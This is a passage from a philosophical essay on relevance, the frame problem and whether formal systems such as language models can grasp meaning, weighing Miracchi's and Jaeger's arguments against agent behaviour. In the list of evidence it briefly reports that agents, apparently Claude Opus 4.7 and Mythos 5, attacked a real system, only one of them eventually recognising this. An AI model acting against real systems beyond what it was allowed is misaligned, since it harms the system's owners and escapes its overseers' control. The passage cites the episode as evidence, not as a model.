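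Miracchi infers that, because the rule holds only at the level of meaning, no formal procedure could connect the inputs to the right outputs. This doesn't follow from the variety of forms. A transformer already gives the same word different significance in different texts, and it can respond similarly to sentences that share few words. It would need a lot of learned structure to recognise most invitations, but the example doesn't show that it couldn't acquire it.

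The ambiguous email is a better test. Suppose the friend's request for advice and a real invitation contain exactly the same words. If everything else that reaches the reader is also the same, including their past conversations, a person couldn't tell the two apart either. If something differs, a program that receives it could use it to tell them apart. A person can also ask the friend what they meant, and so can a language-model agent, by sending a reply and reading the answer. Miracchi could say that asking brings the environment into the process, but that would apply to the agent as well.

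The philosopher Christopher Peacocke defended a notion of computation that involves meaning, in which a formal process can match a meaningful one under normal conditions. Miracchi replies that appealing to normal conditions isn't enough, because even then the form of the invitation may make no difference to which gift someone brings. That is a good reason to describe the behaviour in terms of invitations and gifts, but it doesn't show that the underlying process is not computation.

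Miracchi allows computation a large role in that process. She compares intelligence to an animal's ability to keep its temperature steady. Several mechanisms produce that ability together, and when one fails another usually compensates, so no single mechanism is identical to the ability. Similarly, no computation would be identical to an agent's sensitivity to what matters, but many computations might produce it together with a body and an environment. Her updated frame problem is how to organise all three so that the whole system uses relevant information in planning and acting.

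Miracchi is optimistic that engineers can solve the relevance problem. She recommends that they describe in ordinary mental terms what the agent can do, describe separately how its parts work, then vary the parts and see what changes in the agent. She and her colleagues applied this approach to six examples from research on legged robots, some of which take advantage of features of the ground without representing them as opportunities. This is closer to Wheeler's position than to Jaeger's. It is still far from dealing with dinner invitations, and Miracchi acknowledges that researchers cannot yet tackle clearly intelligent behaviour in this way.

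### Genuine relevance and performance

An agent has genuine relevance, in Jaeger's sense, if things matter to the agent itself. An agent could perform well, by responding to what matters for its task, without having genuine relevance. Barandiaran and Almendros describe language models in roughly these terms, as systems that carry out tasks structured by a purpose without having purposes of their own. They also warn that people who dismiss the models as mere statistics tend to overlook what the models can do.

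Jaeger does make predictions about performance. He says that algorithms can't compete with people when a situation requires choosing one's own goals, using common sense on the spot, handling ill-defined problems or misleading information, or changing one's frame of reference. The evidence on these is mixed:

- Language models have passed several written tests of common sense that researchers designed to be hard for them, as Barandiaran and Almendros report. Jaeger could fairly object that a written question isn't a situation.
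- The research agents whose papers the original authors rejected did badly at an ill-defined problem, as he would expect.
- Claude Opus 4.7's eventual recognition that it was attacking a real system looks like a change of frame, but Mythos 5 never made that change.
- Choosing one's own goals is hard to test, because agents constantly choose intermediate goals and Jaeger would say that these all derive from a goal that people supplied.

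His claim that an algorithm has only one frame is hard to reconcile with Opus 4.7's change of mind, unless any change of interpretation inside a program counts as part of the same frame, in which case the claim no longer predicts anything about behaviour.

The incompleteness argument in the later paper doesn't imply any particular failure. It is compatible with a simulation that approximates relevance realization, and it sets no limit on how close the approximation can be. Even so, Jaeger and colleagues call it a "pipe dream" that purely algorithmic systems could think and act like human beings. Their claim about action requires an extra premise, that a system to which nothing matters will eventually miss things that people would notice. This might be true, but it needs evidence independent of the definition of an algorithm.

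Miracchi makes the clearest prediction, that formal systems will break when body and environment are not tightly controlled. She cites robots' trouble in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government competition, and the difficulty of applying neural networks to new problems. Some later agents fit the prediction, such as the one that had learned to choose tools largely by name. More recent models handle most surface changes well, which is a difficulty for her view because these changes alter the form and keep the meaning. She could reply that training on so much text has widened the conditions in which form is a good substitute for meaning. If so, the remaining failures should occur mainly outside those conditions, but outsiders can't check where those conditions end for the largest models.

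A single mistake can rarely show whether an agent has reached a limit on what any algorithm can do or lacks memory, information or practice. Better evidence would be a kind of mistake that people rarely make and that agents keep making after their designers have improved all three. Most of the pricing mistakes in Claude's shop aren't evidence of this kind, since better tools and compulsory checks seem to have largely fixed them. Claude's enthusiasm for the onion contract is a better candidate, but nobody has shown that later models would make the same mistake.
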